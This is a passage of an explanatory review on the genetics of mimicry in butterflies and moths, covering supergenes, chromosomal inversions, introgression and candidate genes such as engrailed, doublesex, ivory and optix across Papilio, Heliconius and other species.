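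An inversion would also be unnecessary if the differences that matter are very close together, or if one mutation accounts for a whole morph. The association data cannot distinguish these possibilities. H is therefore less certain to be a supergene than the mimicry region of *P. polytes*, even under the broader definition, which still requires several functional elements. The 2014 team suggested that *engrailed* could contain a row of such elements, each adding to the pattern. This hypothesis, still unconfirmed, would combine Clarke and Sheppard's supergene with Fisher's gradual improvement.

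### How the evidence compares with doublesex

Researchers have reduced the activity of *doublesex* and seen the mimetic pattern fade, deleted its regulatory elements one at a time, and mapped where its protein binds. The evidence for *engrailed* comes from inheritance, associations between variants and morphs, and signs of past selection. The 2014 team found that both *engrailed* and *invected* are active in the developing wings of *P. dardanus*, but did not compare their activity between morphs. The team said such experiments were still needed to confirm the role of *engrailed*.

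Six years later, the function of the *cenea* inversion was also unknown. In 2025, VanKuren and colleagues wrote that the functional parts of supergenes, and the important differences between their alleles, remained essentially unknown. They used gene editing to study *doublesex* in *P. alphenor*.

There is good evidence that one small region distinguishes the morphs of *P. dardanus*, and fairly good evidence that *engrailed* is the important gene in it. *Invected* may also contribute, because a regulatory element near the two genes could act on both. The most useful next experiment would be to reduce the activity of each gene separately in one wing of a mimetic pupa, as the Japanese team did with *doublesex*. If the wing kept its mimetic pattern when *engrailed* activity was reduced, that would be strong evidence against *engrailed* as the important gene.

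### Nijhout's case for a large first step

Nijhout (2003), in *Polymorphic mimicry in Papilio dardanus*, studied H by measuring wings before anyone had linked it to a particular gene. He counted at least 11 alleles and examined how they affect different parts of the colour pattern. He argued for a large first step on developmental grounds. Because one gene influences many parts of the pattern, a single new allele could change them together and produce a substantial resemblance at once, avoiding the poorly protected intermediates that were a problem for Fisher's small steps.

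Nijhout also thought that females had more than one form before mimicry evolved. *Papilio phorcas*, a related species without mimicry, has two female morphs, one of them male-like, and he saw corresponding pattern elements in the females of both species. If both species inherited this variation from a common ancestor, the first mimic could have evolved from a female that already looked unlike the male.

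The 2017 family tree weakens this part of his argument, because *P. constantinus*, whose females do not vary in this way, is closer to *P. dardanus* than *P. phorcas* is. Timmermans and colleagues concede that the sexes could still have differed in the common ancestor if two lineages later lost the difference, but they know of no evidence for this. They also found no *engrailed* variant that distinguished the two female morphs of *P. phorcas*. This result is weaker than it looks, because they sequenced only 424 letters of the gene's coding sequence, and a similar test would have found no consistent difference between *cenea* and *hippocoonides* either.

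Nijhout's main point does not depend on *P. phorcas*, but Fisher's objection to Punnett applies to it too. The large effects of today's alleles are weak evidence that the first allele had an equally large effect.

Crosses between Madagascan and mainland butterflies come closer to the conditions in which mimicry first appeared. The first mimetic female would have had one new allele, one ancestral allele and no modifiers that had evolved to improve mimicry. A daughter of a mainland mimic and a Madagascan butterfly also has one allele of each kind, and only half of her other chromosomes come from the mainland. The 2017 team notes that the patterns do not develop cleanly in such crosses. This suggests that the first mimic resembled its model only roughly, even though its mutation may have changed much of the wing.

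## How did Heliconius numata acquire its inversions?

*Heliconius numata* obtained the first inversion in its mimicry region from another species, whereas the mimicry regions of the two swallowtails seem to have evolved within their own lineages. Both sexes of *H. numata* have the mimetic patterns. Because their warning is true, the species is evidence about how a complex signal comes to be inherited as a unit, but not about how a false signal began.

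### Why one warning pattern does not take over

Up to seven morphs of *Heliconius numata* live together in one population. Jiggins (2023), in *Is genetic diversity enhanced by a supergene?*, describes each as a near-perfect mimic of a species in the distantly related genus *Melinaea*.

This variety is harder to explain in a Müllerian mimic than in a Batesian one, because a distasteful butterfly gains from having a common pattern. Birds kill some butterflies while they learn to avoid each pattern. If the birds in an area kill 100, each butterfly has a 1% risk when 10,000 share the pattern, but a 20% risk when only 500 do. According to *Crossing fitness valleys*, this kind of selection should leave one morph and eliminate the rest. Abundant models reduce the problem, since birds will already avoid a scarce *H. numata* morph if they know its model well. But unless all the models give equally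 good protection, the best-protected morph should still replace the others.

Mate choice favours rare wing patterns, which counters the selection by birds for common ones and can keep several patterns in the population. *Polymorphism at a mimicry supergene maintained by opposing frequency-dependent selection pressures* (Chouteau, Llaurens and colleagues, 2017) links this persistence to disassortative mating, in which *H. numata* females tend to mate with males whose wing pattern differs from their own. If nine in ten butterflies share a pattern, most females will favour the one male in ten that has another.

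This explains how a preference could maintain the morphs, but not why females have it. A female that chooses a male with a rare pattern will tend to have some offspring with that pattern, which birds may know less well. The inversions suggest a benefit that could offset this disadvantage.

### Three gene orders at one region

A single region on chromosome 15, called P, controls almost all the differences between *H. numata* morphs. *A Conserved Supergene Locus Controls Colour Pattern Diversity in Heliconius Butterflies* (2006) showed that P matches a region that controls only part of the wing pattern in *H. melpomene* and *H. erato*. Those two species also have pattern genes on other chromosomes, but these genes do not contribute to the differences between *H. numata* morphs.

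Joron, Frezal and colleagues (2011), in *Chromosomal rearrangements maintain a polymorphic supergene controlling butterfly mimicry*, studied 366 *H. numata* offspring from six families. They found no crossovers in a stretch of about 400,000 DNA letters with at least 18 genes. In *H. melpomene*, crossovers separate two pattern genes in the matching region in about 0.9% of offspring. At that rate, about three of the 366 offspring should have had a crossover, and the chance of finding none would be about 4%. The comparison with other parts of the *H. numata* genome was more convincing. Crossovers were so much more frequent there that chance would produce such a difference only about four times in a million.

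Sequencing showed that long pieces of DNA from a single wild population had the genes of this region in different orders, a likely cause. The team then tested other wild butterflies with a reaction that copies the DNA between two chosen sites only if they are close together. An inversion brings new pairs of sites together at its ends, so each gene order gives a positive result with a different pair.

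In 31 butterflies of four morphs, the gene orders matched the wing patterns perfectly, allowing for dominance. A shorter version of the test gave very similar results in 156 butterflies of six morphs. The same association appeared in French Guiana, 2,900 kilometres from the Peruvian populations. But two of 32 *bicoloratus* butterflies tested negative for the expected inversion. The test may have failed because their DNA differed slightly at the chosen sites, or the end of the inversion may accompany the pattern without causing it.

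Joron and colleagues counted two rearrangements. Later work found three adjacent inversions: P1 (about 400,000 DNA letters), P2 (about 200,000) and P3 (about 1.2 million). The inversions occur in three combinations.

| Arrangement | Inversions | Examples of morphs | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestral | None | *silvana*, *illustris* | Recessive to the other two |
| One inversion | P1 | *bicoloratus* | Dominant to the other two |
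| Three inversions | P1, P2 and P3 | *tarapotensis*, *aurora* | Intermediate |

Most other *Heliconius* species also have the ancestral gene order, and the silk moth has broadly the same one. The genes were therefore neighbours long before *H. numata* had several morphs, as they were in *P. dardanus*. P1 was probably the first inversion, because P2 and P3 occur only on chromosomes that also have it. Family trees of the region suggest that P2 and P3 each arose once, within *H. numata*.

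Fewer than 0.7% of wild *H. numata* combine parts of different morphs. Joron and colleagues presume that these butterflies are recombinants, which would mean that the supergene P contains several functional elements. These butterflies are poor mimics, and birds attack such intermediates heavily.

### An inversion from another species

P1 has a different origin from the other two inversions. Jay, Whibley and colleagues (2018), in *Supergene evolution triggered by the introgression of a chromosomal inversion*, tested ten related species for P1 and found it only in *H. pardalinus*, where every population had only the inverted arrangement. In both *H. pardalinus* and *H. numata*, the inversion had the same ends and came with a duplicated piece of about 4,000 DNA letters that the team found only with P1. Two independent inversions would be very unlikely to match so closely, so P1 almost certainly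 arose once.

A single origin leaves the same two possibilities as in the *P. polytes* group: introgression, or an old polymorphism inherited from a common ancestor. *H. numata* and *H. pardalinus* are not sister species, and their closest relatives, *H. ismenius* and *H. elevatus* respectively, lack P1.

The team first counted shared new mutations. *H. numata* and *H. ismenius* are equally closely related to *H. pardalinus*, so without hybridisation each should share about the same number of new mutations with it. Across the genome, *H. numata* shared more than *H. ismenius*, enough to suggest that hybridisation had affected about 6% of the genome. On the piece of chromosome containing P, the estimate was 38% for butterflies with two copies of P1. The excess fell to background levels exactly at the ends of the inversion, and butterflies with the ancestral gene order lacked this peak.

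Jay and colleagues point out that a local excess of this kind does not rule out shared ancestry, because the two species would also share mutations on P1 if they had inherited it from a common ancestor. The team therefore estimated how long ago the two species' copies of P1 separated.

| Event | Estimate (million years ago) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The rest of the two species' genomes diverged | 3.59 | 3.37–3.75 |
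| The duplication, and probably P1, arose | 2.41 | 1.96–2.71 |
| Last common ancestor of P1 copies in both species | 2.30 | 1.98–2.63 |
| Last common ancestor of P1 copies in *H. numata* | 2.24 | 1.89–2.59 |

If the species had each inherited P1 from a common ancestor, their copies should have been diverging at least since the species split. The copies diverged about 1.3 million years too recently for that. The comparison is not quite decisive, because an inversion that arose just before the split would also look younger than the rest of the genome, as Zhang and colleagues proposed for *P. polytes*.

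The family trees are harder to reconcile with shared ancestry. Outside the inversion, *H. numata* grouped with *H. ismenius*, as expected. Within it, *H. numata* chromosomes with P1 usually grouped with *H. pardalinus* and *H. elevatus*. This is the pattern expected if P1 arose in the *H. pardalinus* lineage and then entered *H. numata*. If P1 had moved the other way, the *H. pardalinus* copies should have grouped with *H. numata* and *H. ismenius*. Some parts of the inversion gave mixed results, but the same parts also did in species unaffected by this transfer, so older interbreeding or chance inheritance could explain them.

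The team places the transfer between 2.30 and 2.24 million years ago. That range is much too precise to take literally, because the intervals around its two limits overlap almost completely. All the dates also depend on an earlier estimate of when this group split from the lineage of *H. cydno*. The order of events is better supported than the number of years between them.

*H. numata* acquired P1 abruptly. A hybrid inherited the whole segment at once, and its descendants could pass it on by mating with ordinary *H. numata* while losing most of the other foreign DNA. P1 now differs from the ancestral arrangement at up to 7,000 positions. Many of those differences had accumulated one at a time in another lineage before the transfer, and more have probably appeared since.

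Jay and colleagues attribute the difference to 1.3 million years of independent evolution by an inverted segment in *H. pardalinus*, but by their dates the segment was inverted for only the last 100,000 to 200,000 of those years. Before the inversion, the barrier between species separated the segment from *H. numata*. The inversion mattered most after the transfer, when it prevented recombination from breaking up the foreign segment.

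It is less certain that a finished wing pattern arrived with P1. The *bicoloratus* morph is dark, matches common butterflies in the foothills of the Andes, and has about seven times the protection of the ancestral morphs. But that protection was measured in today's butterflies, and most patterns associated with P1 in *H. numata* do not occur in *H. pardalinus*. The first hybrid descendants may have had a useful pattern immediately, but much of the variety evolved later.

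### How harmful mutations keep the ancestral order

The inversions give good protection, but they have not replaced the ancestral gene order. Joron Lab's *A key role for deleterious mutations* summarises an explanation that Paul Jay, Mathieu Chouteau and colleagues published in 2021. The inversions contain many harmful mutations and many transposable elements, which are pieces of DNA that can copy themselves into new places. Caterpillars with two copies of an inverted arrangement survive very poorly, so the benefits of mimicry go mainly to butterflies with one inverted and one ancestral chromosome.

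A new inversion can carry harmful mutations, as the mimetic allele of *P. polytes* may. While the inversion is rare, almost every copy is paired with a chromosome in the ancestral order, so recombination cannot easily remove the mutations. If they are recessive, the partner chromosome largely masks their effects, and more can accumulate. Once the inversion becomes common, more caterpillars inherit two copies of it and die.

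A simple calculation shows where this process stops. Suppose that butterflies with two ancestral chromosomes have a fitness of 1, those with one inverted chromosome have 1 + s, and those with two have 1 − d. If mating is random, the inverted share of chromosomes settles at

s / (2s + d).

With s = 0.2 and d = 0.8, values chosen only for illustration, the inversion settles at about 17% of chromosomes. About 31% of fertilised eggs have at least one copy, but fewer than 3% have two. The inversion never reaches half of all chromosomes in this model, however large the benefit s is. If two copies were as good as one, the inversion would replace the ancestral order completely.

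Because of this harm, females also benefit from preferring males with a different pattern. If both parents have one copy of the same inversion, a quarter of their offspring inherit two copies, and with d = 0.8 the parents lose about a fifth of all their offspring. A female avoids that loss by choosing a mate without the inversion. A project report on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, suggests that the mating preference may have evolved in response to the harmful mutations.

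The death of caterpillars with two copies of P1 complicates some of the earlier evidence for mate choice. Jay and colleagues noted in 2018 that wild populations have fewer butterflies with two copies than expected, and attributed the shortage to mating between unlike partners. But the caterpillar deaths would also cause a shortage among adults. Observations of mating can test mate choice directly, and counts of eggs or newly hatched caterpillars with two copies could help separate its effect from that of later deaths.

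It is also unclear what kept P1 from taking over at first. Two copies cannot always have been so harmful, because every *H. pardalinus* has two. P1 has an excess of protein-altering changes in that species too, so some of the harmful mutations may have arrived with it. The most damaging ones probably came later, or else they do more harm in *H. numata* than in *H. pardalinus*. Until they accumulated, differences in the local abundance of models may have helped preserve the ancestral morphs, because a pattern that protects well in the foothills may protect poorly in the lowlands.

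The polymorphism may also affect the rest of the genome. In a 2023 study that Jiggins discusses in his commentary, Rodríguez de Cara and colleagues found higher genetic diversity in *H. numata* populations with several morphs than in related species or in populations with one morph. Populations with several morphs also differed little genetically from one another across the Amazon basin. One possible reason is that females prefer unfamiliar patterns, so immigrants find mates easily and spread their genes. The comparison cannot establish this, since populations with one morph may differ in other ways.

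### Two kinds of dominance

Clarke and Sheppard's crosses with *P. dardanus* suggested that selection strengthens dominance between alleles that normally occur together. Le Poul, Whibley and colleagues (2014) tested this idea in *H. numata* in *Evolution of dominance mechanisms at a butterfly mimicry supergene*. They bred butterflies with 16 different pairings of alleles and compared photographs of their wings point by point. For each pairing, they took the wing area where the two pure morphs differ and calculated roughly what share of it matched the more dominant morph in the mixed butterfly. A score of 1 means complete dominance, and 0.5 means neither allele dominates overall.

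The average was 0.83 for alleles from the same population and 0.71 for alleles from neighbouring populations. In six of the eight pairs from the same population, one allele dominated across the whole wing. Pairs from different populations more often produced a mosaic, with one allele dominant in some areas and the other elsewhere. This agrees with the *P. dardanus* crosses, although *H. numata* is distasteful and uses a different region of the genome.

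Two pairs from the same population had low scores, but neither seems to produce badly protected butterflies. *Elegans* and *aurora* look so alike that an intermediate may still resemble both. A butterfly with one *tarapotensis* and one *arcuella* allele looks like a third morph, *timaeus*, which matches other distasteful species in the area. Incomplete dominance can therefore persist under selection when predators already recognise the resulting pattern as a warning.

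Le Poul and colleagues found that dominance among the inverted alleles depends mostly on colour. Where one parent morph's wing is black and the other's is orange or yellow, the offspring's wing is usually black, and orange usually dominates yellow. This rule predicted the colour of 79% of the wing area where the parent morphs differed. It worked less well when one allele had the ancestral gene order, because ancestral alleles were recessive across the whole wing, whatever colours they produced. For example, yellow from an inverted allele replaced black from an ancestral one at 37% of the relevant points, compared with 4% when both alleles were inverted.

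The dominance of inverted alleles over ancestral ones fits Haldane's sieve, but it could also have evolved after the inversions spread, through modifiers inside them. The sieve does not obviously explain why *bicoloratus* is dominant to morphs with all three inversions, since its arrangement is older than theirs. The colour rule explains this better, because *bicoloratus* is the darker morph and black is usually dominant. Age and dominance therefore correspond less closely in *H. numata* than they seem to in *P. polytes*.

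Nobody has identified the molecular mechanism that makes the inverted alleles dominant over the ancestral ones. Le Poul and colleagues suggest that regulatory changes make the genes on inverted chromosomes more active, or that something produced by those chromosomes reduces the activity of the ancestral alleles. A project summary from ANR, the French research funding agency, reports that gene activity in butterflies with two different alleles resembles that in butterflies with two copies of one allele, which would fit either suggestion.

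### Separate sites for separate parts of the wing

Pattern genes are hard to find within an inversion, because butterflies inherit all its variants together. In *Supergene formation*, Jay, Leroy and colleagues (2022) avoided much of this problem by comparing butterflies within the same class of arrangement. Chromosomes with the same gene order can recombine normally, which should separate unrelated variants.

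The team sequenced 131 butterflies and used 102 in the main analysis. Software aligned photographs of their wings and recorded whether each of about 100,000 points was black, orange or yellow. The team then looked for DNA variants associated with differences in the whole wing or in particular parts of it. They found 19 regions with such variants, all within P.

Some regions were associated with a yellow band across the forewing, another with yellow patches at the forewing tip, and others with the amount of black on the hindwing. Even within one gene, *cortex*, some variants were associated with changes in yellow on the forewing and others with changes in black on the hindwing. Nearly all the most strongly associated variants were outside protein-coding sequences, so they probably affect gene regulation.

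This is the best evidence among the three species for a supergene made of separate parts, each with its own effect on the wing. In *P. alphenor*, by contrast, deleting any one of four elements of *doublesex* altered the whole mimetic pattern. But the *H. numata* evidence consists only of associations. Selection removes poor combinations, so variants at separate sites can stay associated even where recombination is normal. Some of the 19 regions could therefore be associated with a wing feature only because they occur with another region that affects it. A gene for mate choice could also appear to be a pattern gene if it occurred mainly with one pattern. Jay, Leroy and colleagues mention this possibility but think it unlikely to explain so many associations.

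The regions suggest that P evolved in two stages. Some, including one in the gene *parn*, are associated with colour in butterflies with and without inversions, and some of the genes also affect wing patterns in other *Heliconius* species. These sites probably affected the wing before the inversions arose, so an inversion that kept a good combination of their variants together would have been useful from the start.

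Other variants occur in only some of the morphs with all three inversions. An inversion begins as a single chromosome, so differences among its descendants must have appeared later. Most were probably new mutations, though rare exchanges with ancestral chromosomes could have brought in older variants. Turner's sieve predicts such additions, because an inversion creates tight linkage over a long stretch of chromosome.

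*H. ismenius* has local forms that closely resemble some *H. numata* morphs, but genes on chromosomes 10 and 18 control most of their pattern, and chromosome 15 has only minor effects. Very similar wings can therefore have different genetic causes, even in sister species. In *H. numata*, control seems to have become concentrated in P because P gained new sites, not because pattern genes moved there from other chromosomes.

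### From cortex to ivory

For several years, *cortex* was the leading candidate for the most important gene in P. The *bicoloratus* morph had helped researchers narrow the search. Its chromosomes carry P1, like those of one group of morphs, but lack P2 and P3, like those of the other. They can therefore recombine with the chromosomes of any other morph along part of the region. Comparisons using this property pointed to a short stretch around *cortex*, as did comparisons of wing patterns in *H. melpomene* and *H. erato*. The activity of *cortex* also differs between *H. numata* morphs during wing development.

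But *cortex* belongs to a family of genes that regulate cell division, and most of the variants near it were outside its protein-coding sequence. Such variants can control another gene nearby. The same stretch of chromosome contains *ivory*, a gene that cells copy into RNA but do not use to make a protein. A pale strain of captive *H. melpomene*, also called ivory, has a large deletion in this region.

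In 2024, researchers separated the effects of the two genes by editing them in other butterflies. Painted ladies with a disabled *cortex* gene had normal wing patterns, while small deletions at the start of *ivory* turned dark scales pale. Earlier experiments had seemed to show that *cortex* controls wing colour, but those experiments may also have damaged *ivory*. Researchers therefore began to treat *ivory* as the more likely pattern gene.

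The associations in *H. numata* still stand, but their interpretation changes. Variants inside *cortex* may be regulatory elements of *ivory*. If so, several of the 19 regions could act through one gene, as the new elements of *doublesex* do. Regions near *parn* and *wash* may act through those genes instead, though regulatory elements can also affect distant genes. P very probably meets the broader definition of a supergene, but it is less certain to contain several pattern genes than the number of associated regions suggests. Editing *ivory* and its neighbours one at a time in *H. numata* would help settle this. The same question applies to the moth *Chetone histrio*, in which *Genetic parallelism underpins convergent mimicry coloration in Lepidoptera* (2026) describes a similar inversion containing *ivory*.

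## Why do the same few genes control mimicry in unrelated species?

The moth *Chetone histrio* and the butterfly *H. numata* diverged about 120 million years ago, yet they have similar wings and similar inversions around the same gene. Both belong to the "tiger" mimicry ring, a group of more than 100 tropical American butterfly and moth species that share patterns of orange, black and yellow. Most species in the ring are chemically defended, so their warning is true. In *Genetic parallelism underpins convergent mimicry coloration in Lepidoptera across 120 million years*, Ben Chehida, van der Heijden and colleagues (2026) looked for the genes behind these patterns in the moth and seven butterfly species, including *H. numata*.

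### Two genes in the tiger mimics

In many of these species, populations in different regions match different versions of the tiger pattern, such as those with or without a yellow band across the forewing. The team sequenced 285 wild butterflies from four species of Ithomiini, the group that dominates the ring, and searched their whole genomes for variants associated with the band. In all four species, these variants clustered in *ivory*.

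The stretch of DNA associated with the band was in nearly the same place in all four species. It was in the first intron of *ivory* (a piece that cells cut out of the RNA copy), between about 26,000 and 34,000 letters from the start of the gene. In three of the species, variants that predicted the band perfectly lay within a stretch of 1,155 to 2,140 letters. The common ancestor of the four species lived about 28 million years ago.

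A second set of scans compared black and orange hindwings. In four species of Ithomiini, this difference was associated with variants near *optix*, a gene already known to control colour in other butterflies. The analysis of *Heliconius pardalinus* instead used 82 offspring of crosses between two subspecies. Yellow on the forewing mapped to a region containing *ivory*, and orange mapped to a region containing *optix*. Another region, on chromosome 13, also affected orange on the hindwing.

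The evidence is strongest in *Mechanitis messenoides*, where the researchers also disabled both genes. Disabling *ivory* turned black and orange scales yellow, and disabling *optix* turned orange scales black. In normal pupae, *ivory* was active across the whole forewing in the form without a band, but in the banded form it was inactive where the band would appear.

The evidence is weaker for the moth. Its inversion is about a million DNA letters long. Striped moths have two copies of the ancestral order, while orange-black moths have one or two copies of the inversion, so the inversion is dominant, like P1 in *H. numata*. One end lies between the same two genes as one end of P1, and the other is within eight genes of P1's other end. But variants all along the inversion match the pattern perfectly, so the comparison cannot show whether *ivory* or other genes inside the inversion control the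 pattern.

Palatable mimics use these genes too. *Optix and cortex/ivory/mir-193 again* traces Batesian mimicry in two *Hypolimnas* butterflies to the region around *ivory*, and orange colour in one of them to *optix*. The same genes can therefore produce a true warning in one species and a false one in another.

### Separate mutations in the same places

Related species might use the same gene because they share an allele, as close relatives in *Heliconius* often do after hybridisation. Ben Chehida and colleagues tested this in the Ithomiini using the genomes of another 222 butterflies from 24 species. They found hybridisation between many of the species, but the alleles associated with a pattern in one species were not associated with it in related species. The exception was *Melinaea*, where several species with dark hindwings seem to have exchanged short pieces of DNA near *optix*.

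The test would miss an exchange if the mutation responsible is an insertion, a deletion or a rearrangement, because the scans covered only single-letter variants. Still, it should have detected long exchanged pieces like those seen in *Heliconius*. The associated stretches of *ivory* have no clear sequence similarity between the four species. Separate mutations in the same part of the same gene are the best explanation. The two *Hypolimnas* species also differ in which non-coding stretches are associated with their white markings, which suggests they too evolved these markings independently.

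### Doublesex in other swallowtails

Rare mixtures of traits in *Papilio memnon* led Clarke and Sheppard to propose a row of pattern genes. Komata, Lin and colleagues found two *doublesex* alleles in this species that exactly matched mimetic and non-mimetic females (*Identification of doublesex alleles associated with the female-limited Batesian mimicry polymorphism*, 2016).

Iijima, Kajitani and colleagues sequenced 11 butterflies from Taiwan (*Parallel evolution of Batesian mimicry supergene in two Papilio butterflies*, 2018). Outside the sex chromosomes, three long regions differed strongly between the mimetic and non-mimetic genomes they assembled. Two of these regions contained inversions, but neither inversion consistently accompanied the wing pattern. The third region, around *doublesex*, had no inversion and matched the pattern in all ten females. The team also tested 45 wild butterflies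 for reversed DNA at the ends of this region and found none.

Recombination nevertheless seems to be rare across this region, which is 150,000 to 168,000 letters long depending on the allele. Iijima and colleagues suggest that repeated sequences and transposable elements, which are unusually common there, prevent the two chromosomes from exchanging segments. But such DNA also builds up wherever recombination is already rare, so it could be a result of low recombination rather than its cause. The team also suggests that an inversion once separated the alleles and later turned back. One end of the region coincides exactly with an end of the *P. polytes* inversion, which makes this idea more plausible.

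The *P. memnon* alleles do not descend from those of *P. polytes*. Both *P. memnon* alleles are more like the non-mimetic *P. polytes* allele than the mimetic one. Their proteins differ from each other by four amino acids, and none of these differences is among the 14 that the team counted in *P. polytes*.

Palmer and Kronforst (2020), in *A shared genetic basis of mimicry across swallowtail butterflies*, added two more species, *P. rumanzovia* and *P. aegeus*. In *P. rumanzovia*, a whole-genome scan produced a single peak, at *doublesex*. They had too few *P. aegeus* for a scan, so they checked only whether variants in *doublesex* separated light females from dark ones. The variants did, but the two morphs also differed elsewhere in the genome, so the case for *doublesex* in this species rests partly on its role in the others.

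| Species | Where the *doublesex* alleles differ most | Inversion |
|---|---|---|
| *P. polytes* | Across the whole gene | Yes |
| *P. memnon* | Across the whole gene | None found |
| *P. rumanzovia* | From exon 2 to exon 6, mostly in non-coding DNA | Not the *P. polytes* one; a smaller one is possible |
| *P. aegeus* | Around exons 1 and 4 | Unknown |

Researchers searched genomes from the whole subgenus for the ends of the *P. polytes* inversion and found them only in the *P. polytes* group. The inversion therefore cannot explain why *doublesex* controls mimicry in the other species.

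### One co-option or several?

Co-option is the use of an existing gene or developmental pathway for a new function. Palmer and Kronforst asked whether wing mimicry co-opted *doublesex* once, in a common ancestor, or several times. In their family tree of the gene, alleles grouped by species rather than by wing pattern. This rules out recent introgression and the simple inheritance seen within the *P. polytes* group, where the same two alleles passed into several species.

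They favour a third possibility, allelic turnover, in which an ancestor already had mimetic and non-mimetic alleles, and new alleles kept arising from the old ones and replacing them. After enough replacements, each species would have its own alleles even though the polymorphism was old. Three findings fit this history. A few variants are associated with wing patterns in more than one species, and closer relatives share more of them. The branches of the *doublesex* tree look longer than those of the genome-wide tree. In all four species, *doublesex* also shows signs that selection has kept several alleles at intermediate frequencies.

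None of these findings is decisive. No combination of species shared more than 19 associated variants, and six of the 11 possible combinations shared none. Close relatives also share more harmless old variants than distant ones do, and some of these could have ended up on mimetic alleles that arose separately. Selection that keeps two alleles common leaves similar signs whether mimicry began once or several times, and in *P. rumanzovia* those signs were no stronger than in about an eighth of the genome. Palmer and Kronforst do not rule out independent origins.

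Comparing wing development has not settled the question either. Sheikh and colleagues studied *P. alphenor* and *P. lowii*, a close relative of *P. memnon* whose lineage separated from that of *P. alphenor* about 15 million years ago. In *P. lowii* caterpillars, the doublesex protein already marks out part of the future wing pattern, whereas in *P. alphenor* it begins as an even burst across the early pupal wing. *P. lowii* has only a small, statistically insignificant rise at that stage.

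The genes further down the pathway are also mostly different. Of the 1,388 genes that differed in activity between mimetic and non-mimetic *P. lowii* females and could be matched to a gene in *P. alphenor*, only 271 (19.5%) also differed between the *P. alphenor* morphs. That is still more overlap than chance would produce. Two separate co-options could explain this pattern, as could a single co-option followed by millions of years of change. Measuring activity in whole wings may also hide similarities, because it averages over different cell types.

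The species share an older role of *doublesex*, which is to make female wings differ from male ones. When Sheikh and colleagues knocked down the gene, non-mimetic females of *P. memnon*, *P. lowii* and *P. rumanzovia* became male-like just as mimetic ones did, so the gene has this role whichever allele a female carries. That may make *doublesex* a likely switch for mimicry limited to females.

### How one gene can coordinate many features

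The yellow band of *Mechanitis messenoides* is a simple example of coordination by co-option. Cells make a very short RNA, *mir-193*, from *ivory*, and this RNA probably represses several pigment genes. If *ivory* and its targets were already working across the wing, a mutation that switched off *ivory* in one area would turn both black and orange scales there yellow, without any change to the pigment genes.

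Something must also determine where the band forms. Ben Chehida and colleagues found five variants perfectly associated with the band in this species, all within a stretch of about 1,500 DNA letters. Some of them alter sequences that resemble the binding sites of four transcription factors present in the pupal wing. These proteins may already be distributed unevenly across the wing, in which case the mutation would only have to link *ivory* to that existing pattern. Nobody has yet tested whether the proteins bind to these sequences.

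This explains how several pigments change together in one place better than it explains how different parts of the wing change together. In the same species, black and orange in the forewing base, the forewing tip and the hindwing are associated with three neighbouring stretches of DNA near *optix*. These are probably separate regulatory elements, so altering all three areas could take three mutations. *Ivory* and *optix* are also on different chromosomes in *Heliconius pardalinus*, and crosses can separate their effects. This causes little trouble for most tiger mimics, because their forms live mainly in different regions. But the two species with inversions around *ivory*, *H. numata* and *Chetone histrio*, have forms that live together.

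In *P. memnon*, the single gene *doublesex* controls both the hindwing pattern and the yellow abdomen of mimetic females, according to *doublesex Controls Both Hindwing and Abdominal Mimicry Traits*. Clarke and Sheppard had assigned these traits to separate genes. If the rare butterflies with mixed traits were recombinants, the crossovers may instead have separated two regulatory elements of *doublesex*, one for the wing and one for the abdomen. In *P. alphenor*, *doublesex* seems to act on hundreds of other genes. A gene like this can have such wide effects because much of the machinery it needs already exists.

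Co-option can also explain why the mutations behind mimicry recur in the same genes. Few genes may be able to change a whole patch of colour without damaging the rest of the body. If a hundred genes could produce the yellow band equally easily, the chance that three other species would use the same gene as the first would be one in a million. With ten such genes, it would be one in a thousand. So either only a handful of genes can produce the band, or some are far more likely to be used than others. Ben Chehida and colleagues also suggest that these stretches of DNA might mutate unusually often. The association scans cannot distinguish a high mutation rate from a shortage of suitable genes, but counting new mutations by comparing offspring with their parents could.

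### Separate parts in the African monarch

The African monarch, *Danaus chrysippus*, is toxic, so its patterns are true warnings. Its main forms live in different parts of Africa and meet in a broad hybrid zone in the east. A supergene of about 150 genes on chromosome 15 controls the forewing's background colour and whether it has a black tip with a white band. De-Kayne, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *Incomplete recombination suppression fuels extensive haplotype diversity*, studied the supergene in 174 butterflies from 14 regions.

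Variants associated with dark or pale background colour lie beside *yellow*, a gene that helps insects make dark pigment. Those associated with the black tip lie in a separate part of the supergene, where butterflies differ in how many copies of a stretch of DNA they have. This resembles the older idea of a supergene, with separate parts for separate effects. *Yellow* also acts much closer to pigment production than *doublesex* does, so a gene does not need to be high in a developmental pathway to control part of a warning pattern.

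Researchers had recognised three main versions of this supergene, but De-Kayne and colleagues found at least six distinct groups of alleles, separated by several inversions and other rearrangements. In part of East Africa, some butterflies also have chromosome 15 fused to the female sex chromosome. Because chromosomes do not recombine in female butterflies, an allele on the fused chromosome cannot exchange DNA with other alleles.

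Elsewhere the separation is incomplete. The team found many recombinant chromosomes in wild butterflies, some from crossovers between neighbouring inversions and others from crossovers within a single inversion. The dark allele at *yellow* has moved onto a different version of the supergene at least twice. Such exchanges can produce new combinations of existing parts, as when the crossover in *P. polytes* combined a *romulus* forewing pattern with a *polytes* hindwing pattern. They also let researchers test the parts separately, which is impossible in the inversion of *Chetone histrio*.

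Even this large supergene does not control the whole pattern. De-Kayne and colleagues found variants on several other chromosomes associated with dark or pale background colour, and a gene on another chromosome controls a white hindwing form in West Africa. Geography alone is unlikely to explain the associations on other chromosomes, because the populations are genetically very similar outside a few regions of the genome, and a second scan using only butterflies from the hybrid zone gave broadly the same results.

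### What the searches could have missed

Ben Chehida and colleagues conclude that the modifiers of the tiger patterns lie next to *ivory* and *optix*, whereas Fisher expected modifiers to be scattered across the genome. Their scans are good evidence that these two genes act as switches, but much weaker evidence against scattered modifiers.

Each scan used between 40 and 111 butterflies and tested a very large number of variants. To avoid false alarms, the team divided the usual 5% significance level by the number of tests. With a million tests (a round number chosen for illustration), chance alone must be able to produce a result no more than once in 20 million tries. In a sample of n butterflies, a variant then has about an even chance of passing if it explains the following share of the differences in pattern:

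1 − e^(−29.7/n).

| Butterflies in the scan | Share of the differences a variant must explain |
|---|---|
| 40 | 52% |
| 61 | 39% |
| 111 | 23% |
| 580 | 5% |

A switch that explains nearly all the variation is easy to find in any of these samples. Even the largest scan would usually miss a modifier that explains 5%, and it could miss all ten if there were ten such modifiers on ten chromosomes.

The team's scoring method made small effects even harder to find. They scored most patterns as present or absent, so a variant that shifted the edge of a yellow band or narrowed it would hardly affect the score. For the hindwings of *Mechanitis messenoides*, they also measured the black pattern from photographs, and the result again pointed to *optix*. This makes the role of *optix* as a switch more certain, but the sample was no larger.

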